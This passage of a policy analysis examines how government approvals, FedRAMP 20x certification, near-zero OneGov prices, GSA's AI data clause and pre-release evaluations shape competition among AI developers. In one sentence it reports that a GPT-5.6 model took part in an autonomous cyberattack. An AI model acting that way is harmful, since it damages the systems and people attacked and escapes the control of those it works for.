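Most developers have reached classified networks through a host, a company that already has an approved system. Preparing such a system is slow. Microsoft spent 18 months on its isolated version of GPT-4, including time overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the executive in charge, told Manson that his team had not been sure how to do it. Stern found a similar pattern in medical devices, where regulators take longest to approve the first device of a new type.

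A host's approval covers the building, the isolated network and the monitoring for intruders. A developer that installs its model there can rely on the host's evidence for these and has to account only for what it adds. If a review covered 400 security controls and the host already met 320, the developer would have to address only the other 80. The host's cleared staff can also run the model, so the developer needs fewer cleared engineers of its own.

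Anthropic entered this way through Palantir, whose system ran on Amazon's cloud, according to Palantir. In April 2025 Anthropic also joined FedStart, a programme in which Palantir runs other companies' applications inside its own approved systems.

In October 2022 only Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had IL6 approval for their cloud services, according to Palantir (2022). Google and Oracle have since signed agreements that cover the same level, but a developer still has only a handful of possible hosts.

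Suppose a government office would pay a start-up $10 million a year for the next five years. Getting its own approval would cost the start-up $5 million and the first two years of revenue, leaving it with $25 million. If it sold through a host, it could start immediately and collect $50 million. A host with no competitors could take half of that and leave the start-up no worse off than going alone. If several hosts were competing, the start-up could keep much more.

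A host could also refuse a rival's model or delay installing it. There seems to be no public case of this, and a host has good reason to offer the models its customers want. But a developer facing a delay might not be able to tell whether the host's reasons were security or competition.

Palantir may be becoming harder for AI developers to avoid. Its IL5 and IL6 approvals now extend beyond the cloud to computers on military premises and in the field, which Palantir calls "Authorize Once, Use Many." A developer that offers its models through Palantir's software could reach many more users without going through approval again, but it would depend on Palantir for all of that access.

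An agency that wants an open model such as Beam or Nemotron can download it and choose any host that will run it, so no single host can keep the model out of the government market. However, its developer may earn little from government use because anyone can download the model.

### FedRAMP 20x so far

FedRAMP 20x gives unclassified cloud services a more open route because it requires no sponsor. Companies also supply measurements called Key Security Indicators instead of the written descriptions of security used in the old process, such as a paragraph about how staff log in. For example, a company might report that 998 of its 1,000 staff accounts require a second proof of identity, and software could repeat the check every day.

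FedRAMP's automated checks should suit companies that change their products often, because the checks are easy to repeat. They may also favour young companies, whose systems are usually newer and easier to measure. But a company may concentrate on what FedRAMP measures and neglect the rest. The company also supplies the measurements itself, so somebody has to verify that it reports them honestly.

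The table gives the results as of early November 2026, from FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. The pilot certifications predate the final rules and are more limited.

| Class | Nearest old level | Full certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | 7 | 0 |
| B | Low | 0 | 12 |
| C | Moderate | 1 | 14 |
| D | High | 0 | 0 |

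Perplexity holds the only full Class C certification. Nearly 100 products are in the queue, including some from Anthropic and the network-equipment maker Cisco. Google and OpenAI already have pilot certifications, as do smaller companies such as Filevine, which makes software for lawyers. The process appears open to many kinds of company. It is too early to say how many will sell anything, and FedRAMP admits that it lacks data on how widely agencies use the products it has certified.

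Class B is open, although nobody has a full certification yet. FedRAMP has finished its 20x rules only for Classes A to C, according to MeriTalk. A newcomer whose service handles the most sensitive unclassified data, which falls under Class D, must still use the old process, and that closes to new certifications in June 2027. If the Class D rules are not ready by then, companies that already have the old "high" authorization could face no new competitors for a while.

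Companies with an authorized service have another advantage because they can use it to offer agencies new models. In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies inside ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). A newcomer with an equally good model would first have to get its service through the authorization queue.

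One of the GPT-5.6 models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier. FedRAMP mainly assesses how well a cloud service protects data, so it is a poor test of how the service's model will behave.

### Prices close to zero

Certification costs money, yet several AI companies charge agencies almost nothing. Under GSA's OneGov programme in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants for $1 per agency, Google for 47 cents and xAI for 42 cents. Perplexity later offered its assistant for 25 cents.

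Cheap offers make it easier for agencies to test an AI model without a long argument over the budget, and officials may learn from the test what to ask for when they run a real competition. A low price can also help a young company, because it gives agencies a reason to try a company they don't know.

But a rival may not be able to match the price. If an assistant costs its developer $5 a month per user to run, supplying an agency of 10,000 people for a year costs $600,000. OpenAI can treat that as advertising, but a small developer may need the income.

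Whether a giveaway keeps rivals out for long depends on how much it would cost the agency to switch suppliers when the offer ends. If moving to an equally good assistant would cost $900,000, the current supplier could charge up to that much more than its rival over the next contract and recover what it lost on the offer. If moving would cost only $200,000, the supplier could not recover its loss. Agencies can replace a simple chat assistant fairly easily, so a giveaway is more likely to be profitable for a supplier whose model is built into an agency's other software. Perplexity's offer ends in March 2027, and the prices agencies pay afterwards will be better evidence of whether rivals are shut out than the offers themselves.

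Small firms had little part in OneGov at first. GSA has since made its first direct OneGov agreement with a company certified under 8(a), a federal programme for small businesses whose owners are socially and economically disadvantaged. The company, US AI of Maryland, is unrelated to GSA's USAi service. MeriTalk reports that agencies can try its product for two weeks for $1 and then buy it at discounts of up to 30 percent.

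US AI sells a platform on which agencies build applications with whichever approved models they choose, so it doesn't compete directly with OpenAI or Google. Low model prices may increase demand for such a platform if agencies can use cheap models on it, but a small company with its own model doesn't get this benefit.

### Conditions on "unbiased" models

The Pentagon has been adding a requirement while FedRAMP has been removing one. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued guidance on buying "unbiased" language models, which follows an executive order that President Trump signed in 2025. Models must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty, but each part of the department can adapt the contract language to the risk of the purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

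A supplier may have to provide its usage policy, documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers. For riskier uses, officials can ask how the developer trained and tested the model. If they send written notice that an answer seems to break the principles, the supplier has 15 business days to respond. The terms also cover subcontractors, and the department can treat failure to correct the problem as a breach of contract, according to MeriTalk.

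A frontier developer can do most of this easily because it already has the documents. A company that builds on someone else's model may not be able to get them. Companies closer to the original developer will generally have more information, as the guidance notes, and the amount required can vary. Correcting an answer is harder. In three weeks, a small firm could rewrite its instructions to the model, but only the developer could retrain a closed model. The reporting duties in S. 5601 would put application firms in a similar position.

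The bigger uncertainty is that officials could apply the principles unevenly, a concern Lyskawa raised. If an assistant answers a million questions a year and gives one questionable answer in every 100,000, users will have ten to report. A reasonable official would ask the supplier to fix them, but a hostile one could use them to end the contract. It is too early to know which response will be more common, and the guidance sets no date by which every office must apply it. For now, the guidance adds a modest cost for most suppliers and a larger risk for any that officials already dislike.

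### France, Britain and China

French ministries must keep particularly sensitive data in cloud services that meet a strict national standard, SecNumCloud. Shareholders from outside the European Union may own no more than 24 percent each of a qualifying host, and no more than 39 percent together. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral, the leading French developer, to use its models on French computers. American technology can still enter this market through a French-controlled host. Thales, a defence contractor, controls a company that sells Google's cloud services and was certified in December 2025.

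Britain has no domestically owned frontier developer, so it relies more on American companies. A contractor there also needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance for secret work. But foreign ownership has not kept the largest suppliers out. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence agreed to buy an isolated cloud from Google for £400 million.

China buys mostly from its own developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there, and a company must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. Chinese officials still have several strong domestic developers to choose from. Early in 2025, many local governments installed DeepSeek's open model on their own computers.

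National preference can therefore increase the number of developers in the world while leaving each government fewer to buy from. Suppose three countries have government markets of equal size, and the same four developers share each market equally. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,500 in each country. If each government then splits its purchases equally between two domestic developers, there are six developers and the worldwide index falls to 1,667, but the index in each country rises to 5,000.

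China loses less from such a policy than France would, because it has more domestic developers. Smaller countries may prefer to build a national system with foreign help. South Korea is doing so in a US government-brokered deal that includes Reflection, a young American developer, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). The deal gives Reflection another government customer, although South Korea will still depend partly on a foreign supplier.

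The index also treats all developers as equally good. If a government's domestic models are a year behind the best foreign ones, staying independent means using worse software, however many developers there are in the world.

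## Does government approval help a developer win private customers?

Governments buy too little frontier AI for their choice of supplier to determine how concentrated the whole market is, but entry requirements could still concentrate it if private customers follow the government's choices. If government approval increased Anthropic's sales by 1 percent, the gain would be about $680 million a year at its third-quarter sales rate, more than three times the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon award.

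In the earlier example of five developers, excluding the two smallest from classified work barely raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the two markets combined. But if the three approved developers also took a tenth of those two developers' private sales, the index for the commercial market alone would rise from 2,500 to about 2,566. If they took half, it would rise to about 2,910.

Approval could affect a developer's private sales through government contract terms, reputation, early access to powerful models, or data and other inputs that the developer gets from government work.

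### GSA's clause on government data

Most contractors that sell AI to civilian agencies use another company's model or build on one, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The terms of their contracts can therefore affect which developers they buy from. On September 28, 2026, GSA issued GSAR 552.239-7001, a clause on protecting government data in large language model systems. It took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its own regulations before it completes formal rulemaking.

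The clause applies only if the government buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains. It would apply if the start-up in Virginia sold its report summarizer to an agency through GSA. It normally would not apply to an architecture firm that designed a courthouse for GSA and whose staff used a chatbot to draft emails.

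A draft published in June would have covered any language model that processed government data, and the Coalition feared that officials would apply it to contractors' everyday office tools. Contractors might then have bought approved models for their own staff as well as for the government, giving approved developers more private sales. The final version mostly leaves contractors free to use any model internally.

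The clause also has a flow-down requirement, under which a contractor must impose some of the same terms on any subcontractor that helps design, develop, deploy or run the AI system and handles government data. The contractor must make its best efforts to vet these subcontractors. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that the contractor can rely partly on their written assurances and on existing evidence, such as FedRAMP documents. Government data must also generally stay on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorized services, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A contractor can therefore build more easily on the services of a developer with FedRAMP authorization.

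Contractors need not pass on the terms about foreign ownership and control to the developer of a "fully open" model, one whose code, training data and weights are all published. Will (2026) points out in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that this exception does not cover models with only their weights published. But according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a supplier counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. A developer that publishes its weights and never sees the agency's data should therefore avoid most of the terms that contractors must pass on.

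### Would contractors offer fewer models?

A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before it adds or replaces a model. If it offers five models and each developer replaces its model every four months, the contractor must send 15 notices a year. With two models, it would send six. It also needs each developer to tell it quickly about security incidents, because it has 72 hours to report any that may affect government data.

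The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told GSA that software companies usually lack the bargaining power to make a developer accept special government terms. A contractor might therefore keep only the developers that agree. This would affect private sales only if the contractor also dropped the other developers' models from the product it sells to private customers.

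Suppose a software company earns $40 million a year in profit from private customers, and a separate government version of its product would cost $2 million a year. Offering everyone the shorter list of models is cheaper only if the company loses less than 5 percent of its private profit by doing so. For a company with $4 million in private profit, the limit is 50 percent. Small companies are therefore more likely to drop models for all their customers, but they also buy less from developers. A company could instead stop selling through GSA. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that some companies warned in their comments on the June draft that they might look for government contracts elsewhere.

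Other parts of the clause work against lock-in. Contractors must let agencies export their data in open or standard formats and may not impose restrictions that seriously hinder a move to another service. If easier exports cut the $6 million switching cost in the earlier example by $1.5 million, a rival would need to offer a discount of $1.5 million a year instead of $2 million. The agency would still have to test and approve the new model. It might also have to pay for any fine-tuning again, because the old contractor normally has to delete its customized version.

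Because the government can suspend use of a model at any time, contractors have a reason to keep a second one available. The clause could therefore lead some contractors to offer fewer models and others to offer more.

So far, the evidence that the clause affects private sales is weak. The clause has been in force only since October, and no contractor seems to have said publicly that it dropped a model because of the clause. Most of the warnings came from companies and trade groups discussing the June draft, and GSA then changed several of the terms they disliked. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, said the draft could burden small businesses disproportionately. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, argued that such firms often lack the legal departments to interpret vague requirements. Even after the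 changes, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thought that parts of the clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

### Who asks for federal certification?

When defence contractors store certain sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings, in an outside cloud, the service must meet FedRAMP's moderate standard or an equivalent. This rule applies to privately owned factories and engineering firms, but only for the government information they hold.

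FedRAMP authorization also makes it easier for a developer to sell to state and local governments. A 2021 Texas law generally requires cloud services used by state agencies to have a state certification, and the state accepts FedRAMP authorization as grounds for granting one. GovRAMP, a nonprofit that reviews cloud services for state and local governments, offers a quicker route to companies that FedRAMP has already authorized.

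Banks and hospitals are freer to choose suppliers without federal certification. In 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, US bank regulators treated independent audits and certifications as useful evidence of security but did not require FedRAMP. The health-privacy law does not require hospitals to buy certified software either. Both kinds of customer often accept a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's security controls, so a developer without federal certification can still compete by getting one. Electricity companies must meet security standards specific to their industry, and Microsoft cites its FedRAMP authorizations when it explains how its cloud can help them do so.

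FedRAMP documents could still save a private customer some work. Suppose a bank normally spends $60,000 reviewing a new supplier's security, and the documents cut that by half. On a $1 million contract, the $30,000 saving equals a 3 percent discount, which a slightly better model could easily outweigh. On a $50,000 subscription, the same saving would probably determine which supplier the bank chooses. Certification may therefore help most with small purchases, for which a full security review is hardest to justify.

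A facility clearance is less useful for attracting private customers, partly because the clearance rules forbid companies from using it in advertising. Customers can learn about a company's classified work from press releases and news reports, so the company may still gain some prestige with them.

The evidence that government approval helps a developer win other customers by improving its reputation is strong for defence contractors and for states such as Texas, because written rules require or reward federal certification. The evidence is weak for banks and hospitals, whose rules make certification useful at most and do not show that they would choose a certified developer over an equally good uncertified one. By contrast, a recognized agency's credit rating could directly reduce the capital that a broker had to hold. Anthropic's growth after its exclusion also suggests that official disapproval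 did not drive away most of its customers.

### Early access to powerful models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models before release. A developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before it releases a model to other "trusted partners", according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Those partners get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure. A May draft had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

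The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks as part of this system, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A developer without government ties can therefore refuse an evaluation and still sell its model.

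Taking part could shorten a developer's market lead. If a model leads the market for four months, a 30-day wait takes up a quarter of that time. The loss is smaller if the developer would have spent the month on its own safety tests anyway.

Developers that already do classified work may also learn more from the evaluation. Officials presumably cannot show classified questions to staff without clearances or explain to them exactly why a model failed. A developer with cleared staff could therefore fix the problem sooner, which would benefit its private customers. This is an inference from the benchmarks being classified, and officials may have ways to share enough detail with all developers.

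Private customers presumably cannot see the scores either. A bank might know that a developer took part but not how well its model did, and taking part is weak evidence that the model is safe. But if most large developers take part, customers may wonder about one that refuses. Will reports that officials said in August they would review only closed models. Developers of open models would therefore avoid the delay but could not reassure customers by taking part.

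The best-documented case of restricted access started before the order. The Congressional Research Service reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, limiting access because of the model's hacking ability. On June 9, in collaboration with the government, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, it released Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards for general use, to the public.

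Customers outside the programme therefore waited about two months for a comparable model, and the version they got was more restricted. This could hurt a security company competing with a Glasswing partner. Suppose the two companies normally split 12 contracts a year, one each month. If the partner won every contract for two months, the other company would win five that year instead of six, losing a sixth of its usual business. It might lose more if the customers it lost stayed with the partner afterwards.

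That is a disadvantage for a customer, but it is less clear that developers without government approval suffer. Anthropic started Glasswing while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, so a developer evidently does not need the Pentagon's favour to offer selected customers early access. Collaborating with the government on Mythos 5 also did not protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department's directive that month.

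The online essay *Dawn of the "national security" tier of AI* predicts that the government will take the most capable models into a separate tier above the consumer and business markets. Its author calls these "amateur thoughts" and wrote them while the White House was still considering whether to vet models. If the prediction came true, a developer outside that tier might be unable to sell its best models. The public release of Fable 5 suggests that this has not happened yet, although Mythos 5 is a partial example.

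There is good evidence that selected customers can get powerful models first, and they probably gain from it. We have only weak evidence that this early access draws private customers towards developers with government ties.

### Data, computing power and expertise

A developer might also learn something from government work that improves the model it sells to everyone. But GSA's clause bars contractors from using government data to train or improve models for other customers unless the contract expressly allows it. The Business Software Alliance had asked for more freedom to use such data, including to improve commercial products if the developer took adequate precautions.

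Contractors can keep what the clause calls "general capability gains", as long as these do not incorporate, derive from or reveal government data. For example, if officials complained that a model often misread tables, the developer could presumably write its own practice examples and fix the problem for all its customers. Developers can therefore apply experience from government work to their private business without using government data. The clause covers only GSA contracts, and the terms on data in classified contracts are mostly secret.

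The government also has supercomputers. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to combine AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. The Energy Department then signed agreements to collaborate with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These agreements do not show that any developer has trained a commercial model on a government computer. Even $100 million in computing time a year would be only about 0.25 percent of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though it could be very valuable to a young developer.

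A developer's size seems to matter more than its government sales in getting energy. An executive order of July 2025 promised faster federal permits for large data centres. Projects could qualify if they needed more than 100 megawatts of new electricity for AI or if their sponsors committed at least $500 million. A large developer could meet either test without selling anything to the government. But officials can also choose other projects for faster permits, so a company they like could have an advantage. The order is not evidence that they have favoured the government's AI suppliers.

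Of the inputs that government gives developers, expertise has the best evidence. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, on software that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic said the software was 96 percent accurate in early tests and already in use on Claude. The next month, OpenAI reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with another attack, the flaws could have let an intruder take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

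Private customers benefited in both cases, since they use the same products. However, the government's help made these products safer, not more capable, and it came through voluntary partnerships instead of procurement contracts. A developer could in principle get this help without a clearance or a sale to the government, but government testers have limited time and will probably spend most of it on the best-known models. Anthropic also said it would share its approach with an industry group, which could help its rivals catch up.

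There is moderate evidence that developers gain expertise by working with the government. The evidence for gains in computing power and energy permits is weak, and the GSA terms are evidence against any large advantage from data.

### How to tell whether approval carries over

The most useful test would compare approved developers with equally capable ones that lack approval. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each receives 10 percent of hospitals' spending on AI. One gets FedRAMP certification, and a year later it has 14 percent while the other has 11. The other gained 1 percentage point without certification, so a first estimate of the effect is 3 points rather than the full 4. That estimate would be too high if the certified developer had taken customers directly from the other, because each such sale would count twice in the gap between them, raising one share and lowering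 the other.

As with clearance backlogs, researchers could use FedRAMP's queue to compare companies that applied at about the same time but received their certificates months apart. If each company's private sales rose soon after it was certified, whether early or late, certification would be a likely cause.

The table lists an observation that would support each route, along with another explanation that researchers would need to rule out.

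| Route | Evidence of carry-over | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Software companies drop models from their private products soon after accepting the GSA clause | The dropped models were worse or more expensive |
| Reputation | Banks and hospitals move spending to newly certified developers | The developers released better models at the same time |
| Early access | Glasswing partners stay with Anthropic after rivals release equally good models | The partners were already loyal customers |
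| Inputs | A commercial model improves most in the fields where its developer works with the government | The developer was already investing in those fields |

The Anthropic dispute allows a test in the opposite direction, because the company lost its approval. A researcher with access to sales records could compare spending by customers who sell to the Pentagon with spending by those who do not. Total revenue would hide any difference because it combines the two groups. If defence manufacturers cut their spending on Claude while similar manufacturers without military work did not, contract terms would be the likely reason. If companies with no government business also cut back, official disapproval probably damaged Anthropic's reputation.
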